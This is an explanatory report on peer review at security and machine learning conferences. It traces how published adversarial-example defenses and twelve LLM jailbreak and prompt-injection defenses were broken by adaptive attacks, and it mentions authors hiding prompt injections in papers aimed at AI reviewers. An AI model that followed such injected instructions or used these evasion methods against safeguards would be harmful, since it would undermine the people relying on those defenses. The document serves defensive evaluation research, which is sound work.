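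On November 4 the researchers receive a "major revision" and a list of tasks due December 2: run the averaged attack, test a seller with a limited number of uploads, and report how many legitimate pictures the defense blocks. The averaged attack reduces accuracy from 70 to 35 percent, but a seller limited to 200 uploads rarely succeeds. The researchers stop claiming that the classifier is robust and instead claim that the defense makes evasion harder for sellers. The same reviewers check the tasks and announce their decision on December 16.

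The researchers submit to ICLR on September 16, describing a general method for robust classification. The reviews appear on October 29. One reviewer points to earlier defenses that used random changes and asks what is new. Another wants a proof, or at least an explanation, of why shifting and smoothing work better together than separately. The third asks for results on a larger image dataset and a comparison with the best defenses on a public ranking, and none of the three asks about sellers.

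This reviewer may also ask for the averaged attack, since many people who review robustness papers know it well. If the reviewer doesn't, a stranger can run the attack and post the result under the paper. The authors have until November 11 to answer and upload a new version, and the extra page leaves room for the new experiment. But reviewers may ignore changes that go far beyond the original paper, so turning the paper into a study of marketplace sellers would be risky. The decision is due on December 9.

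NDSS keeps rejected papers private. Authors could submit a rejected NDSS paper to USENIX Security on January 26, 2027, and the reviewers would probably not know about the earlier submission. Authors could also submit a paper rejected by ICLR, but a reviewer who searched for the title could find the earlier reviews and the authors' names.

ICLR's 2027 submission limit is another obstacle for security researchers. Each author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. An author qualifies by having published in a listed conference or journal. The list covers machine learning, language, computer vision, general AI and robotics, but includes no security conferences. A researcher with ten papers at S&P and none at the listed venues could therefore submit only one paper without a qualified co-author. ICLR acknowledged that the rule could restrict established researchers from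 other fields and invited suggestions for additions to the list.

### Submissions and reviewers

*Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a member of the program committee, reports that the symposium accepted 118 of 925 papers in the first cycle and 135 of 1,070 in the second, or 12.7 percent of 1,995 submissions overall. In 2021 it accepted 12.1 percent of 952, so the program doubled in size while the acceptance rate stayed about the same.

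NDSS grew even faster. Okhravi and Pöpper (2025), in *NDSS’25 Statistics*, counted 1,311 valid submissions, up from 694 the year before. The committee accepted 211, or 16.1 percent. The acceptance rate was 20.3 percent in the summer cycle and 14.5 percent in the much larger fall cycle. NDSS was founded for network security, but the security of AI and machine learning was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers.

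The NDSS committee reviewed 1,481 papers in 2026 and accepted 265, including 142 after a major revision, according to the Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026). More than half of the accepted papers had therefore gone through a second round of work with the same reviewers. The committee eventually accepted 87.3 percent of the papers given a major revision. USENIX abolished major revisions in the same year and now allows only about two weeks of small corrections. A USENIX reviewer who thinks a defense needs a new attack experiment has to either accept the paper without it or reject the paper and suggest the experiment for a later submission.

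ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, or 27.4 percent. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many of them presumably after seeing the reviews. ICLR accepted 39 percent of the papers that received a decision, but the 27.4 percent figure is better for comparison with the security conferences, because S&P and NDSS do not let authors withdraw papers after seeing the reviews. ICML accepted 26.6 percent in 2026.

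These rates do not show which field has higher standards. A conference that attracts many very weak papers can have a low acceptance rate and still be lenient with the rest. The risk of submitting to ICLR is also different, because authors have one chance a year but face no ban if their paper is rejected.

Reviewers' workloads also differ. In 2025, 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews for NDSS, or about 22 each. At ICLR in 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. A security reviewer sees enough papers in a season to compare them, and the committee is small enough for the chairs to choose each member individually. ICLR has to recruit many of its reviewers from its authors, and for 2027 it requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers.

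### How reviewers judge

At S&P in 2022, Ananta Soneji and colleagues presented a study of how security researchers review papers. They interviewed 21 people who had served on the committees of leading security conferences. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewers had a list of questions but followed up on interesting answers. The title, *"Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system"*, is a quote from a participant.

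Participants thought the main weaknesses were that reviewers lacked objective measures for evaluating papers and that the outcome depended too much on which reviewers a paper happened to get. Soneji and colleagues recommended, above all, more mentoring for new reviewers. Interviews can show what reviewers think they are doing, but not how often chance changes a decision. The study also included no machine learning reviewers for comparison.

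NeurIPS has twice measured how much chance affects which papers it accepts. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Neither committee knew which papers were in the experiment. They disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers, or 26 percent.

That may sound tolerable, but most submissions are rejected anyway, so even careless committees would often agree. If two committees each accept a share p of the papers at random, they disagree on a share of

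2p(1 − p)

In 2014 the committees accepted about 26 percent of the papers in the experiment. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 39 percent. They disagreed less often than that, but each committee still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 percent. At that year's acceptance rate of 22.7 percent, random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35 percent. Again, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Consistency had hardly changed since 2014, while the conference had grown more than fivefold.

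Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also checked what had become of the 2014 submissions. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no relation to how often other researchers later cited them. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognizing weak papers but bad at recognizing the best ones.

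The leading security conferences do not seem to have published a similar experiment. Their smaller committees and longer discussions might make their decisions more consistent, but Soneji and colleagues' participants were not confident of this. Consistent decisions about a defense paper could still be wrong, because two committees might overlook the same weak attack experiment.

### AI in papers and reviews

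Peer review has recently become a target for attacks the field studies. Some authors hide prompt injections in their papers in case a reviewer gives the paper to a language model, and the chairs of USENIX Security and CCS reserved the right in 2026 to desk-reject such papers. CCS also forbids reviewers to upload any part of a submission to a public AI service and removes those who do from the committee.

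ICLR ran two detection programs on its 2026 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had marked as entirely machine-written. It did not punish people for using AI to polish a review, partly because such programs make mistakes. It was stricter about references to nonexistent papers. Software flagged suspicious references, at least three people checked each affected paper, and the chairs desk-rejected papers with confirmed fabrications. USENIX suggests that authors check their own papers with the same open-source tool its chairs will use.

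ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 requires authors to describe their use of AI both in the paper and on the submission form. ICLR also warned reviewers that all their own papers could be rejected if they submit AI-generated falsehoods or misreport how they used AI.

Honestly disclosing AI use could count against a paper. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the statement on AI use, and had six AI systems review each version. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. A statement that an AI agent had run the experiments significantly lowered ratings from three systems. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference.

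The experiment did not involve human reviewers, so it cannot show what happened to real submissions. But it gives authors a reason to be vague about how they used AI, and some already are. Of the 160 real statements that Leysen and colleagues read, none said that no AI was used, and some were as general as "assist with writing this paper", which could mean anything from correcting commas to producing the text. The AI reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement, so replacing people with several such systems would not remove chance from the process.

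An ordinary security flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, did the most damage to ICLR's 2026 review. During the discussion period, someone exploited it to publish the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many of the papers. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. The conference's chairs closed the discussion, reset all scores to what they were before it began, and assigned new area chairs, who had to estimate how the discussion would have ended.

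### Reputations and written rules

Researchers often say that security reviewers want a realistic attacker and a deployed target, while machine learning reviewers want novelty, theory and good results on standard benchmarks. The invented reviews above follow these generalizations, but the conferences' written rules support only some of the generalizations.

USENIX and CCS require in writing that papers assume a realistic attacker. S&P and CCS both require theoretical papers to make a convincing case for their practical relevance. None of the four conferences formally requires an attack on a deployed system, and attacking one does not guarantee acceptance. The S&P reviewer who wrote the blog post noticed that papers reporting real vulnerabilities were still rejected.

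ICLR, a machine learning conference, asks reviewers about novelty and significance but tells them not to reject a paper merely because its results fall short of the best published ones. None of the seven conferences mentions adaptive attacks in these general rules, so reviewers decide whether to ask for one. Nobody seems to have tested the two fields' reputations for reviewing in the obvious way, by sending the same attack and defense papers to committees from both.

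The two fields' conference rules have become more alike. S&P and USENIX no longer offer major revisions, so their authors, like those at machine learning conferences, get a decision on a paper close to the one they submitted. S&P gives each accepted paper a talk of about five to seven minutes followed by a poster, and most machine learning papers have long been presented as posters. After the security conferences limited the number of papers per author, ICLR did the same for 2027, though its limit of 20 is generous. ICLR's chairs wrote that they found it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to so many papers.

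S&P took its policy on generative AI from SaTML, a conference that serves both fields. Some researchers also work in both fields. The 2027 S&P committee includes Nicolas Papernot, who organized several of the machine learning workshops, and Sahar Abdelnabi, whose AISec paper introduced indirect prompt injection.

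## Defenses that passed review and later failed

Since 2016, researchers have tested published defenses with stronger attacks than the designers had used and reported how much protection was left. They found that leading conferences in both security and machine learning had accepted defenses that offered little or none, which gives some evidence of what reviewers in each field let through. One kind of testing error explains many of these cases.

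### How a defense can hide the gradient

An attacker with full access to a classifier usually follows its gradient. The standard attack, *projected gradient descent*, alters an image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a set limit. A defense can stop this attack by making the gradient useless, even if images that fool the classifier still exist within that limit. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

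Suppose a picture consists of a single pixel with a brightness x between 0 and 1. A classifier computes the score

s(x) = 11 − 20x

and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. The picture shows a stop sign and has a brightness of 0.52, so the score is 0.6 and the answer is right. The attacker may change the brightness by at most 0.05. The gradient is −20, so the attacker knows that brightening the picture lowers the score. At 0.57 the score is −0.4, and the classifier answers "speed limit".

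The designer adds a defense that rounds the brightness to one decimal place before the classifier sees it. The original 0.52 becomes 0.5, with a score of 1. A tiny change, to 0.521, still gives 0.5 and a score of 1. The gradient is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point, and the designer reports that the defense works. But 0.57, which is as close to 0.52 as it was before, rounds to 0.6 and scores −1, which is the wrong answer. An attacker could find it by trying a bigger step or by computing the gradient without the rounding.

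With one pixel, the designer could check every permitted value and notice the problem. A real picture has thousands of pixel values, so the designer has to test the defense with attacks instead. A failed attack looks the same whether the defense is strong or the gradient is hidden.

### Defensive distillation and MagNet

Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues presented *defensive distillation* at S&P in 2016. They trained one network on ordinary labels, then trained a second on the probabilities the first one produced (for example, 90 percent a 7 and 8 percent a 1). This appeared to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent.

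In July of that year, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reported a success rate of 96.4 percent on handwritten digits, after changing 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. They had only slightly modified a standard attack. Distillation makes the network's internal scores very large before the last step, called softmax, turns them into probabilities. If two classes have scores that differ by d, the lower one gets a probability of

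1 / (1 + e^d)

Defensive distillation enlarges the gaps between a network's class scores. If two classes have scores that differ by d, the lower-scoring one gets a probability of 1/(1 + eᵈ). When d is 2, this is about 12 percent, and a small change to the picture visibly affects it. When d is 200, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which many programs store as zero. The ranking of the classes and the network's mistakes stay the same, but the attack no longer has a gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes to the attack.

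In the same month, the designers, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense withstood two older attacks, one of which they had used in the original paper. Both pairs of researchers could be right, because Carlini and Wagner had explained why an unmodified attack would fail. Papernot and McDaniel later revised the method. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes the revision as a remedy for numerical instability, while *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) presents it as an attempt to get past gradient masking.

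S&P accepted a refutation of defensive distillation a year after it accepted the defense itself. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), presented at the 2017 symposium, introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on networks trained with or without distillation. Many researchers later used these attacks to test other defenses.

MagNet, a defense published at CCS in 2017, tries to reject images that look unlike normal ones and to move the rest closer to normal. Carlini and Wagner posted a re-evaluation that November, within weeks of the conference, and concluded that MagNet and another recent defense were "not robust to adversarial examples".

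### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Also in November 2017, Carlini and Wagner presented *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* at AISec. They tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. A detector tries to recognize and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Most of the seven papers were preprints at the time, although ICLR had accepted one for its main conference and one for its workshop track. The study therefore shows more about how researchers tested their own work than about how well reviewers checked it.

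Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three attackers, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues:

- A *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know that there is a detector.
- A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

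Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The detector from ICLR's main conference, by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, caught 99 percent of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81 percent, and it also rejected 28 percent of ordinary pictures. In its designers' tests on large photographs, another detector caught 80 percent of adversarial examples with no false alarms. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, it caught 62 percent and raised false alarms on 37 percent of ordinary pictures.

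None of the ten detectors withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. One, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, caught 98.5 percent of the zero-knowledge attacks on handwritten digits. The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it every time and had to change the pictures only about 10 percent more than if there had been no detector. The limited-knowledge attacker, who trained a substitute on other data, succeeded 98 percent of the time.

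Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel based another detector on a statistical difference they had found between ordinary and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the pictures, a cause the detector's designers had not suspected. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the pixels at the edge are almost always completely black, and attacks left faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures of objects. An attacker who knew about the detector could also evade it by leaving the edges unchanged.

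The best of the ten detectors measured how much a network's answers varied when parts of it were randomly switched off. It had caught 96 percent of adversarial digits from simple attacks, but the perfect-knowledge attacker fooled it 98 percent of the time. On color pictures the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only detector they had not completely broken.

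### The defenses of ICLR 2018

ICLR accepted new defenses for its 2018 conference. Before the conference met, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-evaluated nine of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, including every accepted defense that was said to resist a white-box attacker but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on the attacker that the designers had set.

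They used the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking caused by the way a defense is built. Some of the defenses included a step like the rounding in the example. Others made random changes to each picture, so a gradient computed for one random choice was misleading for the next. A third group passed the picture through such a long series of computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

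The table covers the five papers for which Athalye and colleagues give both figures. Each figure is the percentage of pictures the classifier still gets right under attack.

| Defense | What it does | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the picture, for example from patches of clean pictures | Over 60% | 0% |
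| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a similar but more typical one | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples made for an earlier network | 16% | 15% |

Of the other methods, accuracy fell to 0 percent for one that randomly switches off neurons and to 5 percent for one that recognizes adversarial examples. Defense-GAN, which resembles PixelDefend, kept 55 percent accuracy. The recognition method's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense. The designers of the input transformations replied that their method might do better against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt the pictures.

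Some of the designers had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. The paper on random resizing called an attack that accounted for more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over many random choices.

The ninth method was *adversarial training* as practiced by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who generated adversarial examples during training and taught the network to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the group's claims. Under attack, the network labeled 47 percent of the color pictures correctly, which is far from secure but better than the combination of thermometer encoding and adversarial training. The designers of that combined defense had trained it against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

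Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of a hidden gradient: an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many; an attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access; an attacker who may change the picture without limit still sometimes fails; random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed; and larger permitted changes do not help the attacker. In each case, an attacker with an advantage does no better than one without it, so something must be wrong with the test.

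Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that they missed some cases, particularly defenses that add random noise to the network.

### The 2019 guide

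In February 2019, Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and six colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses. The group included Papernot, who had led the work on defensive distillation, and Ian Goodfellow, who had helped design thermometer encoding, as well as researchers who had broken those two defenses.

The guide's main advice is to test every new defense with adaptive attacks. It describes testing only with attacks that ignore the defense as "of very limited utility". It also recommends trying at least one attack that does not use the gradient and one that uses only the model's final label, comparing the results with random noise, and switching off parts of the defense one at a time to see which ones matter. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little, because if one fails, the others probably will too.

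The guide is meant for reviewers as well as people who design defenses, and reviewers can make some of the checks without running code. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5. The attacker can then turn every picture into the same gray square. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can get more than about 10 percent right, so a paper that reports 40 percent must have used an attack that failed to find the gray square.

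### Thirteen defenses with better tests

A year later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defenses, six from ICLR, four from ICML and three from NeurIPS. Nearly all designers were trying adaptive attacks by 2020, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018, but the researchers still weakened all thirteen defenses substantially.

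The table lists those for which they give comparable figures, again as the percentage of pictures that the classifier gets right under attack.

| Defense | Conference | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | ICLR 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | NeurIPS 2019 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | ICML 2019 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | ICLR 2020 | About 57% | 43.9% |
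| ME-Net, with adversarial training | ICML 2019 | About 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | ICLR 2020 | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | ICLR 2020 | 55% | 37% |

The accuracy of EMPIR, a defense from ICLR 2020, fell from 13.5 percent under the original attack to 1.5 percent under a new one that made smaller changes. A detector from ICML 2019 was supposed to catch 71.4 percent of adversarial examples but caught none. A defense from NeurIPS 2018 had a claimed accuracy of over 75 percent on digits when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues typically needed to change about 15 pixels to fool it, the same as for an undefended network.

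Ensemble diversity, which combines several networks trained to disagree about unlikely answers, looked robust because its designers had stopped their main attacks after only ten steps. The defense did not hide the gradient, and stronger attacks broke it. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. It fell to 20 percent with 50 steps and 10 percent with 250. Repeating the attack from three different starting points reduced it to 7 percent, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

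Many of the other designers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. ME-Net, for example, removes random pixels from a picture and then reconstructs it. Its designers used a known method for getting around the reconstruction but did not average the gradient over the random choices, although Athalye and colleagues had described both techniques in 2018.

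Other mistakes were much harder to see. Tramèr and colleagues thought the original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training was correct and at first expected the defense to hold. They eventually noticed that the attack used in that evaluation tried to fool all of the defense's detectors when it had to fool only one, so it wasted part of the permitted change to the input.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses before publishing. Twelve teams confirmed the results, and the thirteenth did not reply. The researchers did not dismiss the underlying ideas. The network inside ME-Net, for example, had become moderately robust from training on damaged pictures. They also advised against using their attacks as templates, because anyone can build a weak defense that stops one particular attack.

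### Sabre

In 2024 S&P accepted Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras that filters noise out of a picture before classifying it. They reported that the best attacks on color pictures succeeded 11 percent of the time against Sabre and 29 percent of the time against the best earlier defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, raised the success rate against Sabre to 100 percent by correcting one line of their code.

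The line of code replaced the gradient of Sabre's filter with a rough estimate. Athalye and colleagues had introduced this technique for attacking defenses that have no usable gradient. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, so replacing it discarded information that the attack needed.

Diallo and Patras accepted that the corrected attack worked, then changed the defense to round the pixels, a step the paper had not mentioned. They told Carlini that they had always intended to include it and had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. The attack again succeeded every time on color pictures. It succeeded 21 percent of the time on digits, but other researchers had reported in 2017 an attack success rate of only 13 percent against rounding alone.

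A third version appeared to classify 90 percent of color pictures correctly under attack, but Carlini reduced this to 0 percent on the day that version was released. In June the designers removed the rounding again and said that this fourth version matched their original experiments. Carlini doubted this because the designers' own test now gave 100 percent accuracy, while the paper had reported 93 percent. Changing one setting of the attack lowered the accuracy to 4 percent.

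Sabre's designers also answered the criticism of their tests, and Carlini printed the reply in full. They had written that Sabre resisted adaptive attacks, by which they meant the most effective of several existing attacks, chosen separately for each picture. The term usually means attacks designed specifically against the defense being tested, as the 2019 guide had spelled out. Sabre's designers had left those attacks for future work, and their paper did not explain that it used the term differently.

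The paper also reported that speech recognition was more accurate under attack (up to 95.7 percent) than without an attack (83.6 percent). The designers explained that Sabre filters more strongly when there is more noise. They also reported about 93 percent accuracy at the gray-square limit of 0.5. They accepted the limit in theory but pointed out that a particular attack might not find the gray square. That is correct, but it means the 93 percent figure measured the weakness of the attack.

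Carlini used the guide as a checklist and found that the paper departed from it in at least seven ways. Several of these departures were visible in the paper, and Carlini concluded that qualified reviewers should easily have noticed them. S&P had accepted another defense with a flawed evaluation the year before. Carlini believes reviewers are tempted to accept a paper that promises near-perfect protection over one that offers a small improvement.

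### Twelve defenses for language models

By 2025 many researchers were working on defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). They found that these defenses were being tested less well than defenses for image classifiers had been a decade earlier. Designers usually tried a fixed list of old attacks, or briefly ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defense.

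The researchers used several methods, including one in which a language model generates an attack, gets feedback on how well it worked and generates another. Most of the twelve defenses had let almost no attacks through, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The table gives the attacker's success rate against four of them.

| Defense | What it does | Earlier test | Adaptive attack |
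|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text for the model | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Near 0% | 100% |

PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters that look for suspicious text, still let through 71 percent of the attacks. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its behavior in the two runs. Attacks against MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked.

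Not all of the twelve defenses had passed peer review. S&P had accepted DataSentinel, ICML had accepted MELON, and NeurIPS had accepted Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defense that failed every time. But Model Armor is a commercial product from Google, and the researchers took prompt sandwiching from a teaching website.

Even researchers skilled at breaking defenses built some that failed. Wagner, who had helped defeat distillation, the ten detectors and most of the ICLR defenses, also helped design MetaSecAlign and StruQ, both among the twelve defenses. Chawin Sitawarin, a main contributor to the 2025 attacks, had also worked on StruQ.

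Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively won all 40 challenges. On a selection of the same tasks, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. For image classifiers, programs had been far better than people at finding adversarial examples. The researchers concluded that testing a language model's defenses is more like ordinary computer security, where experts design an attack for each target.

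The attackers in this study had a lot of computing power and could see the suspicion scores that some of the filters gave each attempt. Many real attackers have neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues accepted that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, but they argued that a defense is not secure if someone can overcome it by running a cluster of processors for a day.

The guide had therefore changed how researchers worked on image classifiers, at least for a while, but the change did not carry over to language models. According to the *Full Program* (2025) of RAID, a security conference, Battista Biggio told attendees in October 2025 that the field still needed better tools for finding common mistakes in evaluations.

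### What reviewers could have noticed

Reviewers could have found some of the errors by reading closely. Like the Sabre paper, the paper on error-correcting codes reported an impossible result at the gray-square limit, where its defense still classified nearly 40 percent of the pictures correctly. The paper presented the graph of this result as evidence that the defense did not hide the gradient. NeurIPS accepted the paper on error-correcting codes and S&P accepted Sabre, so reviewers in both fields missed the same warning. Reviewers could also have seen that the paper on ensemble diversity tested its defense with only ten attack steps.

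Other errors were in the code. In one NeurIPS paper, the designers had written their own version of a standard attack and left out an operation that makes its steps a useful size. Nothing in the paper revealed this. Seven of the ten detectors tested in 2017 had no public code, while code for all thirteen defenses tested in 2020 was public or shared on request. Even with the code, a reviewer with 20 other papers to review may not have time to design a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published evaluation of the detector that was supposed to catch 71.4 percent of adversarial examples.

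These studies cannot show which field's reviewers made more mistakes, because critics chose which defenses to test. Tramèr and colleagues picked one defense per idea to cover a variety of ideas, and reported on every defense they selected, whatever the result. Athalye and colleagues came closest to measuring a failure rate. They examined every paper in one category from a single conference, and seven of the nine methods failed. But there is no matching study of S&P or CCS for the same year.

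Carlini is also an author of every re-evaluation described here, so the choice of defenses depends heavily on what he and a changing group of colleagues found interesting. Researchers who attack a defense and fail have less reason to publish, which makes it hard to know how many accepted defenses have survived a serious attack.

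## Systematization of knowledge papers on adversarial machine learning

The re-evaluations of published defenses were research papers that introduced new attacks. Security researchers also write "systematization of knowledge" (SoK) papers, in which they organize, test or correct research that others have published.

### Origin and criteria

S&P has published SoK papers since 2010. According to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a public list of such papers, the idea grew out of a workshop on the science of security in November 2008. David Evans, who gave the 2018 keynote on defining adversarial examples, runs the list.

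The organizers explained why they wanted SoK papers in the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*. People at the conference had complained that their community "seems to lose memory of things that have been done in the past" and produced too many small results that did not add up to better understanding. Some blamed the leading conferences for insisting on novelty. The organizers expected to accept two to four SoK papers and were prepared to accept none. They could not promise that hiring committees would value an SoK paper as much as a research paper, but the same program committee would review both.

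S&P accepted five systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers in the first year, including one by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson on using machine learning to detect network intrusions. The yearly number reached 12 in 2024 and fell back to five in 2025. *SoK Papers in IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* lists 87 in total.

The criteria for surveys have become stricter. An early IEEE call for papers invited "survey papers that provide useful perspectives on major research areas", along with realistic evaluations of competing approaches. For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks for an important new viewpoint on an established area, compelling evidence for or against a long-held belief, or a convincing and comprehensive new taxonomy. The chairs may reject a survey that lacks such insights before full review. The committee judges an SoK paper by its treatment of existing work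 and its value to the community, and gives no credit for new results. Authors must begin the title with "SoK:", a custom that dates from 2013. References no longer count toward the page limit, as they did under the symposium's 2025 rules.

JSys, a journal on computer systems, asks in its guidelines, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers*, for insights that readers could not get from the individual papers. If researchers had published 50 defenses against backdoors, a survey might describe all 50 and group them by method. For an SoK paper, someone might run ten of them on the same models and discover that the best published results came from tests with unusually large triggers.

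A position paper, by contrast, argues for an opinion. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024 and has authors begin their titles with "Position:". In one that won an award that year, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned whether a model should be called private if its developers first train it on text from the open web and apply differential privacy only afterwards. They could make that argument without classifying the literature or re-running anyone's experiments.

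SoK papers spread slowly to the other large security conferences. *Other Conferences with SoK Papers* lists 29 venues, starting with AISec in 2012. EuroS&P, the European version of S&P, has accepted them since it began in 2016. SaTML has accepted them since 2023 and USENIX Security since 2024. NDSS followed in 2026 and leaves the "SoK" prefix optional, as Evans notes in *SoK Papers in NDSS*. CCS is not on the list, although AISec is one of its workshops.

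### How many deal with attacks on machine learning

The next table counts papers from Evans's lists for S&P, EuroS&P, USENIX Security, SaTML, NDSS and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS). It includes those whose titles indicate that they are mainly about attacks on learning systems or defenses against them. Copying a model and recovering its training data both count as attacks. The table excludes papers on using AI for security or crime, fairness, and cryptographic ways of computing with secret data.

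| Year | S&P | EuroS&P | USENIX Security | SaTML | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2017 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 2022 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | – | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2026 | – | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| All years | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 19 |

A dash means that the venue did not yet take SoK papers or that its list has no papers for that year. The lists for S&P, USENIX Security and PETS stop at 2025, so the 2026 total is too low. NDSS and PETS had no papers that fit. The counts exclude SoK papers at workshops such as AISec.

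Four of the 19 papers are borderline inclusions. They cover tools that defeat facial recognition, watermarks in image classifiers, the robustness of "dynamic" deep learning systems, and the perception systems of self-driving cars. Eight of the 19 are about extracting a model or information about its data. Two concern language models, one covering membership inference and the other privacy in systems that look up documents before answering. None of the 19 has "jailbreak" or "prompt injection" in its title, although both were among the field's busiest subjects by 2025.

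### A threat model for the whole field

*SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) combined findings from security and machine learning researchers in one threat model, which follows data through a system. In a self-driving car, for instance, a camera records a sign, software turns the recording into pixel values, a model labels the sign, and the car brakes or drives on. An attacker could put a sticker on the sign, alter the image file, or study the model's outputs. For training, the threat model distinguishes between attackers who can add data, those who can change existing data, and those who can tamper with the learning algorithm.

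Huang and colleagues' 2011 classification covered many of the same topics for spam filters and intrusion detectors. By 2018 there were many more attacks to classify, including adversarial examples for deep networks and attacks on the privacy of training data.

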